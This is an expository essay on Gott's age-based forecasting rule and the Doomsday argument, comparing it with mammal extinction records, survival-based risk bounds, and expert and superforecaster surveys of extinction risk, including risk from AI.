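In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher Elliott Sober thinks that nobody should make a forecast from age alone. He expects most biologists to say that someone without data should go out and get some. In his view, Gott's assumption that we observe things at random moments in their lifetimes is an empirical claim, and the success of the 95% intervals is a weak test of it. He compares it to testing whether a coin is fair by checking that 100 tosses give between 1 and 99 heads. A proper test would use the record to check the assumption's much more specific predictions, such as a 20% chance that a thing 50 years old will last between 33 and 75 more years.

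Monton and Kierland reply that data are sometimes unavailable, and that a person may make a provisional forecast until the data arrive. They also think Sober would have to be no more surprised if a geyser stopped after millions of years than if it stopped after a few seconds. They find no contradiction in such agnosticism but doubt that anyone could maintain it.

The tendency of things with a long past to have a long future is also called the Lindy effect. It holds for some things and fails for others, such as adult dogs and people. Sober cites evidence from the biologist Leigh Van Valen that genera and families within a larger group are about equally likely to die out at any age. Monton and Kierland agree that the direction of the effect depends on the prior, and defend Gott's general idea more firmly than his formula.

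The effect appears in the running times of Broadway shows, which Olum collected for openings between June 1970 and May 1990. Under the Jeffreys prior, each doubling of the running time would contain the same number of shows, but the numbers peaked at 50 to 100 days and then fell sharply. Beyond the peak, leaving out a few very long runs, the distribution was close to T^(−1.7). This is near the 1/T² that Gott's rule requires on Caves's analysis, which explains much of Gott's success with established shows. With an exponent of exactly 1.7, a show past the peak has a 62% chance of running as long again, compared with 50% under Gott's rule. The rule fits new shows much less well. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days, but in Olum's data the figure was 78%.

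Caves accepts that Gott's rule gives the best available forecast when the forecaster can't identify any time scale in the thing's past or future, but he thinks this is rare. In *Survivor (also at CT)* (2007), the economist John Quiggin likewise says the big problem with Gott's approach is its assumption that the forecaster has no other relevant information.

Caves thinks the relevant time scales for the journal *Nature* are easy to identify. He supposes that a periodical that has survived its early years faces changes of readers and managers on the scale of a human lifetime, about 60 years. A constant risk of one in 60 per year gives *Nature* a 13% chance of surviving another 123 years. If the risk falls with age but the 60-year scale still matters somewhat, the chance is about 31%. Gott's rule gives 50%. For another 492 years, the three figures are 0.03%, 2.9% and 20%. Caves does not claim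 that either of his models is right, but a rough idea of what could end a journal is enough to change the forecast by a large factor.

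## Which case humanity is in: age and evidence in forecasts of extinction

Our position could be like that of the visitor to the geysers, who knows only an age, or that of the conspirator at Stonehenge, who knows more than that. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom says it is plainly like the conspirator's, because we have "plenty of extraneous information" that bears on our survival. Gott disagrees. He wrote in 1997 that nobody has records of how long other intelligent species last, so the estimate from age may be the best available.

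Gott and Bostrom mean different things by information. Gott means the completed lifespans of things of the same kind, and there are none for intelligent species. Bostrom counts anything that makes one outcome more probable than another. The conspirator in his example has no data on the lifespans of stone circles and doesn't need any. Gott himself went beyond lifespans in his best forecast for Clinton, which used the constitutional limit of two terms. The lack of data on other intelligent species therefore does not show that humanity's age is our only evidence.

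In his 2007 paper, Gott describes how someone could examine humanity's properties, form a prior from them and then apply the Carter–Leslie shift. He prefers the Jeffreys prior because people's own priors would differ and would rest on "speculation alone". This objection is stronger than the one about missing lifespans, and its strength depends on how good the evidence about extinction is.

### The comparison with mammals

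Gott does use one set of lifespans, as a check. He assumes that those of mammal species, which average 2 million years, follow an exponential distribution, which means a constant risk of about 1 in 2 million per year. A random mammal species then has a 95% chance of lasting between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. Gott finds the similarity to his own interval for humanity sobering. But the two distributions give quite different forecasts inside those limits:

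| Forecast for humanity | Gott's rule, in years | Mammal record |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for further survival | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 50,000 to 7.4 million years |
| Median further survival | 200,000 years | 1.4 million years |
| Chance of another million years | 17% | 61% |
| Chance of extinction within 50,000 years | 20% | 2.5% |
| Chance of extinction within a century | 0.05% | 0.005% |

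The upper limits agree only because of humanity's current age. The mammal limit is 3.7 times the average lifetime, whatever the age of the species, while Gott's is 39 times the present age. When *Homo sapiens* was 20,000 years old, his rule would have given an upper limit of 780,000 years, and if the species reaches 2 million years, it will give 78 million. The mammal limit would be 7.4 million years at both ages. If the risk of extinction is constant, age doesn't affect the forecast, as Gott accepted for radioactive atoms. If the mammal record applies to humanity, it replaces his rule rather than confirming it.

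How well other species' extinction rates apply to humans is uncertain. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects estimates for mammals that range from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which correspond to average species lifetimes from 43 million down to about 560,000 years. Hominin species had a median duration of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Humans have a wide habitat, a large population and a varied diet, which tend to protect a species, but large bodies and long generations sometimes go with higher risk. Humans also face a risk from nuclear weapons that the other species did not.

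### Years, births and bombs

The choice of unit matters even more than the choice between Gott's rule and the mammal record. Counted in years, the rule gives a chance of extinction within the next century of

100 / (200,000 + 100) ≈ 0.05%.

About 130 million people are now born each year, so a century at that rate would bring 13 billion births. With Bostrom's figure of 60 billion births so far, the chance that humanity ends before another 13 billion is 13/73, or about 18%. With other estimates of past births, nearer 117 billion, the chance is 13/130, or 10%. Measuring age in births instead of years therefore multiplies the estimated risk by at least 200. At today's birth rate, 60 billion births would take about 460 years, so counting births gives humanity the same estimated risk as something 460 years old.

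Bostrom's case for counting births instead of years rests on SSA, not on evidence about what might kill people. Neither the forecast based on years nor the one based on births responds to such evidence. Five countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1944 and 1964. Counting in years, the rule's chance of extinction within the following century fell by one part in 10,000 over that period, because the species was twenty years older. Counting in births, the chance changed with the birth rate, but the calculation still took no account of the weapons.

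The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how far Gott's rule can go wrong. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to extinction. On Kennedy's lower figure, the chance of extinction that year was 1 in 3,000. Gott's rule gives about 1 in 200,000 if humanity's age is measured in years, which is far too low by this reckoning, and between 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000 if it is measured in births, which is too high. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, but people can dispute it with evidence about nuclear winter and food supplies, which Gott's rule does not take into account.

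### What survival so far can establish

In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom says that the only legitimate way to get a prior for human survival is to assess the actual threats to it. He mentions nuclear war, germ warfare, self-replicating nanomachines and meteor impacts, and adds that the assessment must also allow for dangers nobody has imagined yet. A list of hazards cannot cover those, but humanity's age can help in assessing natural hazards, because humanity has survived all of them for that long, including the unknown ones.

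Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use how long humanity has survived to estimate upper bounds on its yearly risk of extinction. If that risk is a constant μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). With a risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, a species would have about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so they treat higher risks as almost certainly excluded. With a risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, and they consider higher risks unlikely. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, the second bound tightens to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three bounds come to about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

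This is the same evidence that Gott uses, and the paper cites his 1993 article. But it yields only an upper limit. A risk of zero would fit the record best of all, so getting a probability of extinction out of it requires a prior for μ. One prior reproduces Gott's rule exactly. If every value of μ was equally probable to begin with, the chance that a thing of age A lasts at least Y times as long again is

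∫ e^(−μ(1+Y)A) dμ / ∫ e^(−μA) dμ = 1/(1+Y),

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. This is another form of the 1/T² prior that Caves's analysis requires. It treats a yearly risk between 10% and 20% as no less probable at the outset than one between zero and 10%, which is a strange thing to believe about a species.

A survival record can also mislead, because only survivors can observe it. If observers take a long time to develop, they will always find a long record behind them, however dangerous their past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this observation selection effect. In the simplest, where a single chance event turns early humans into observers, the effect loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two. This is because, under a high extinction rate, the lineages that produced observers would mostly have done so early, and those observers would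 see a short record. The bounds fail only if observers almost never appear before nearly 200,000 years have passed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour spread through Europe and western Asia.

The bounds hold only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, which excludes those that people have created. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the one-in-ten standard, surviving that long rules out only extinction risks above about 1 in 35 per year, so the risk could still be high. Even natural risks may have grown. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite the risk researcher Seth Baum, who cautions that civilisation now has new weaknesses to old threats. For instance, a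 small asteroid impact could be mistaken for a nuclear attack and set off a war.

The birth-clock forecast of a 10% to 18% risk per century is at least 14 times the loosest bound on natural risk. If the forecast is right, nearly all of the risk must come from human activity. That seems odd, because the only information about human activity used in the forecast is the number of births.

### Forecasts from experts and forecasters

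For risks that people create, forecasters have to rely much more on judgement. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that extinction from natural causes is extremely unlikely and that the human-made risks are far less certain, since they involve very rare events, unprecedented ones, or several dangers acting together. The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known estimate, putting the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, with one in ten from artificial intelligence that does not share human goals. Existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, and Ord offers the figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

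Surveys cover different outcomes, so their results are easy to misread. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the results for all causes together, and Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives those for AI. A 2023 survey of AI researchers used a broader outcome, whose wording appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the most recent of these surveys, run in May and June 2026, in which a panel considered catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

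| Survey and cause | Outcome | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, any cause | Extinction by 2100 | Experts 6%, superforecasters 1% |
| 2022 tournament, AI | Extinction by 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| 2023 survey, AI | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date given | AI researchers 5% |
| 2026 panel, AI, slow progress | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | Experts 2% |
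| 2026 panel, AI, rapid progress | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | Experts 10% |
| 2026 panel, any cause, rapid AI progress | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | Experts 15% |

The 2026 figures are the highest probabilities the panel could consistently give to sudden extinction, since anything that killed everyone within five years would also count as the event being forecast. They are not forecasts of extinction itself.

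Researchers disagree more than the median suggests. The 1,321 who answered the 2023 question had a mean of 16.2%, more than three times the median, because some gave very high figures. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something equally bad. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post, cites a worse inconsistency in the same survey, whose respondents expected AI to match humans at all tasks by 2047 but not to automate all human labour until 2116. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the mean was 50.5%, probably because of who chose to come.

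Individual researchers have given higher estimates than the surveys. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of human extinction at about 50% without giving a date. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's head of alignment science put it at more than 10% within a decade. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. Other experts avoid numbers. According to *AI Leads List Of Threats To End Humanity By 2100* (McIntyre, 2026), a Lancet commission concluded that malicious use of AI and nuclear conflict both carry a risk of extinction within 75 years. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear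 war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

Gott's complaint about speculation is partly justified here. Bostrom's critique does not make any of these numbers reliable, and a forecaster has good reasons to distrust them all. But forecasting from age alone does not remove the speculation. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave a risk of extinction six times as high as the superforecasters did, while the estimate from Gott's rule varies by a factor of 200 or more depending on the unit used to measure age.

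The forecasters can also respond to evidence. The 2026 panel raised its estimate of the risk from AI from 2% to 10% when told to assume rapid progress. Even if both figures are wrong, the panel may have been right to raise its estimate. A forecast based on humanity's age would be the same with or without rapid progress.

Bostrom's critique implies that forecasters should treat humanity's age as one piece of evidence among others. Age can supply a starting estimate, and it is the main evidence about natural hazards, since a forecaster who proposes a natural extinction risk of 5% per century has to explain how the species has survived this long. It is very weak evidence about hazards that are only decades old, and it cannot override what people know about them. Those who accept the Carter–Leslie shift would then apply it to the estimate based on all the evidence.

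### Gott's case for a colony on Mars

In 2007 Gott proposed establishing his self-supporting Mars colony within 45 years, because human spaceflight was then about 45 years old and his rule gave it an even chance of lasting that long again. He also treated the Earth as planet number 1 of all the planets on which humans will ever be born. By the reasoning of the tram problem, that gives a 50% chance that there will be at least a second. (The formula is only approximate for so small a number. Counting whole planets, the same prior and likelihood give 39%.)

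Gott's plan for a Mars colony is modest. It requires landing 501 tons on Mars, which covers eight settlers at 50 tons each, plus transport and emergency return vehicles. Gott calculates that the weight NASA had lifted into low orbit in the previous 45 years would have been enough to deliver 2,146 tons there. With four children per couple, the eight settlers could have 8,000 descendants after 300 years. He wants the colony to be self-supporting in case Earth stops funding it.

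Very little of this argument depends on Gott's rule. The danger of staying on one planet follows from the fossil record and from man-made hazards, and the rule, when applied to years, actually makes extinction in the next few thousand years look unlikely. The urgency comes from the fear that spaceflight will end before people settle other planets. Gott does use the rule to estimate how long spaceflight will last, but he also cites ordinary evidence. China gave up its great voyages of exploration, and the target date for a Mars landing slipped from 1982, in Wernher von Braun's plans, to 2019, in President George Bush's 1989 proposal.

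Gott says that a second home might as much as double humanity's long-term prospects, but this benefit cannot come from his rule, which would give a species on two planets the same forecast as a species of the same age on one. How much a colony helps depends on which catastrophes would spare Mars. If each planet's population faced the same constant risk of extinction, independent of the other's, and neither could resettle the other planet, the colony would lengthen humanity's expected survival by half. If survivors on one planet could repopulate the other, the gain could be much larger. A colony would not help against a catastrophe that reached both planets.
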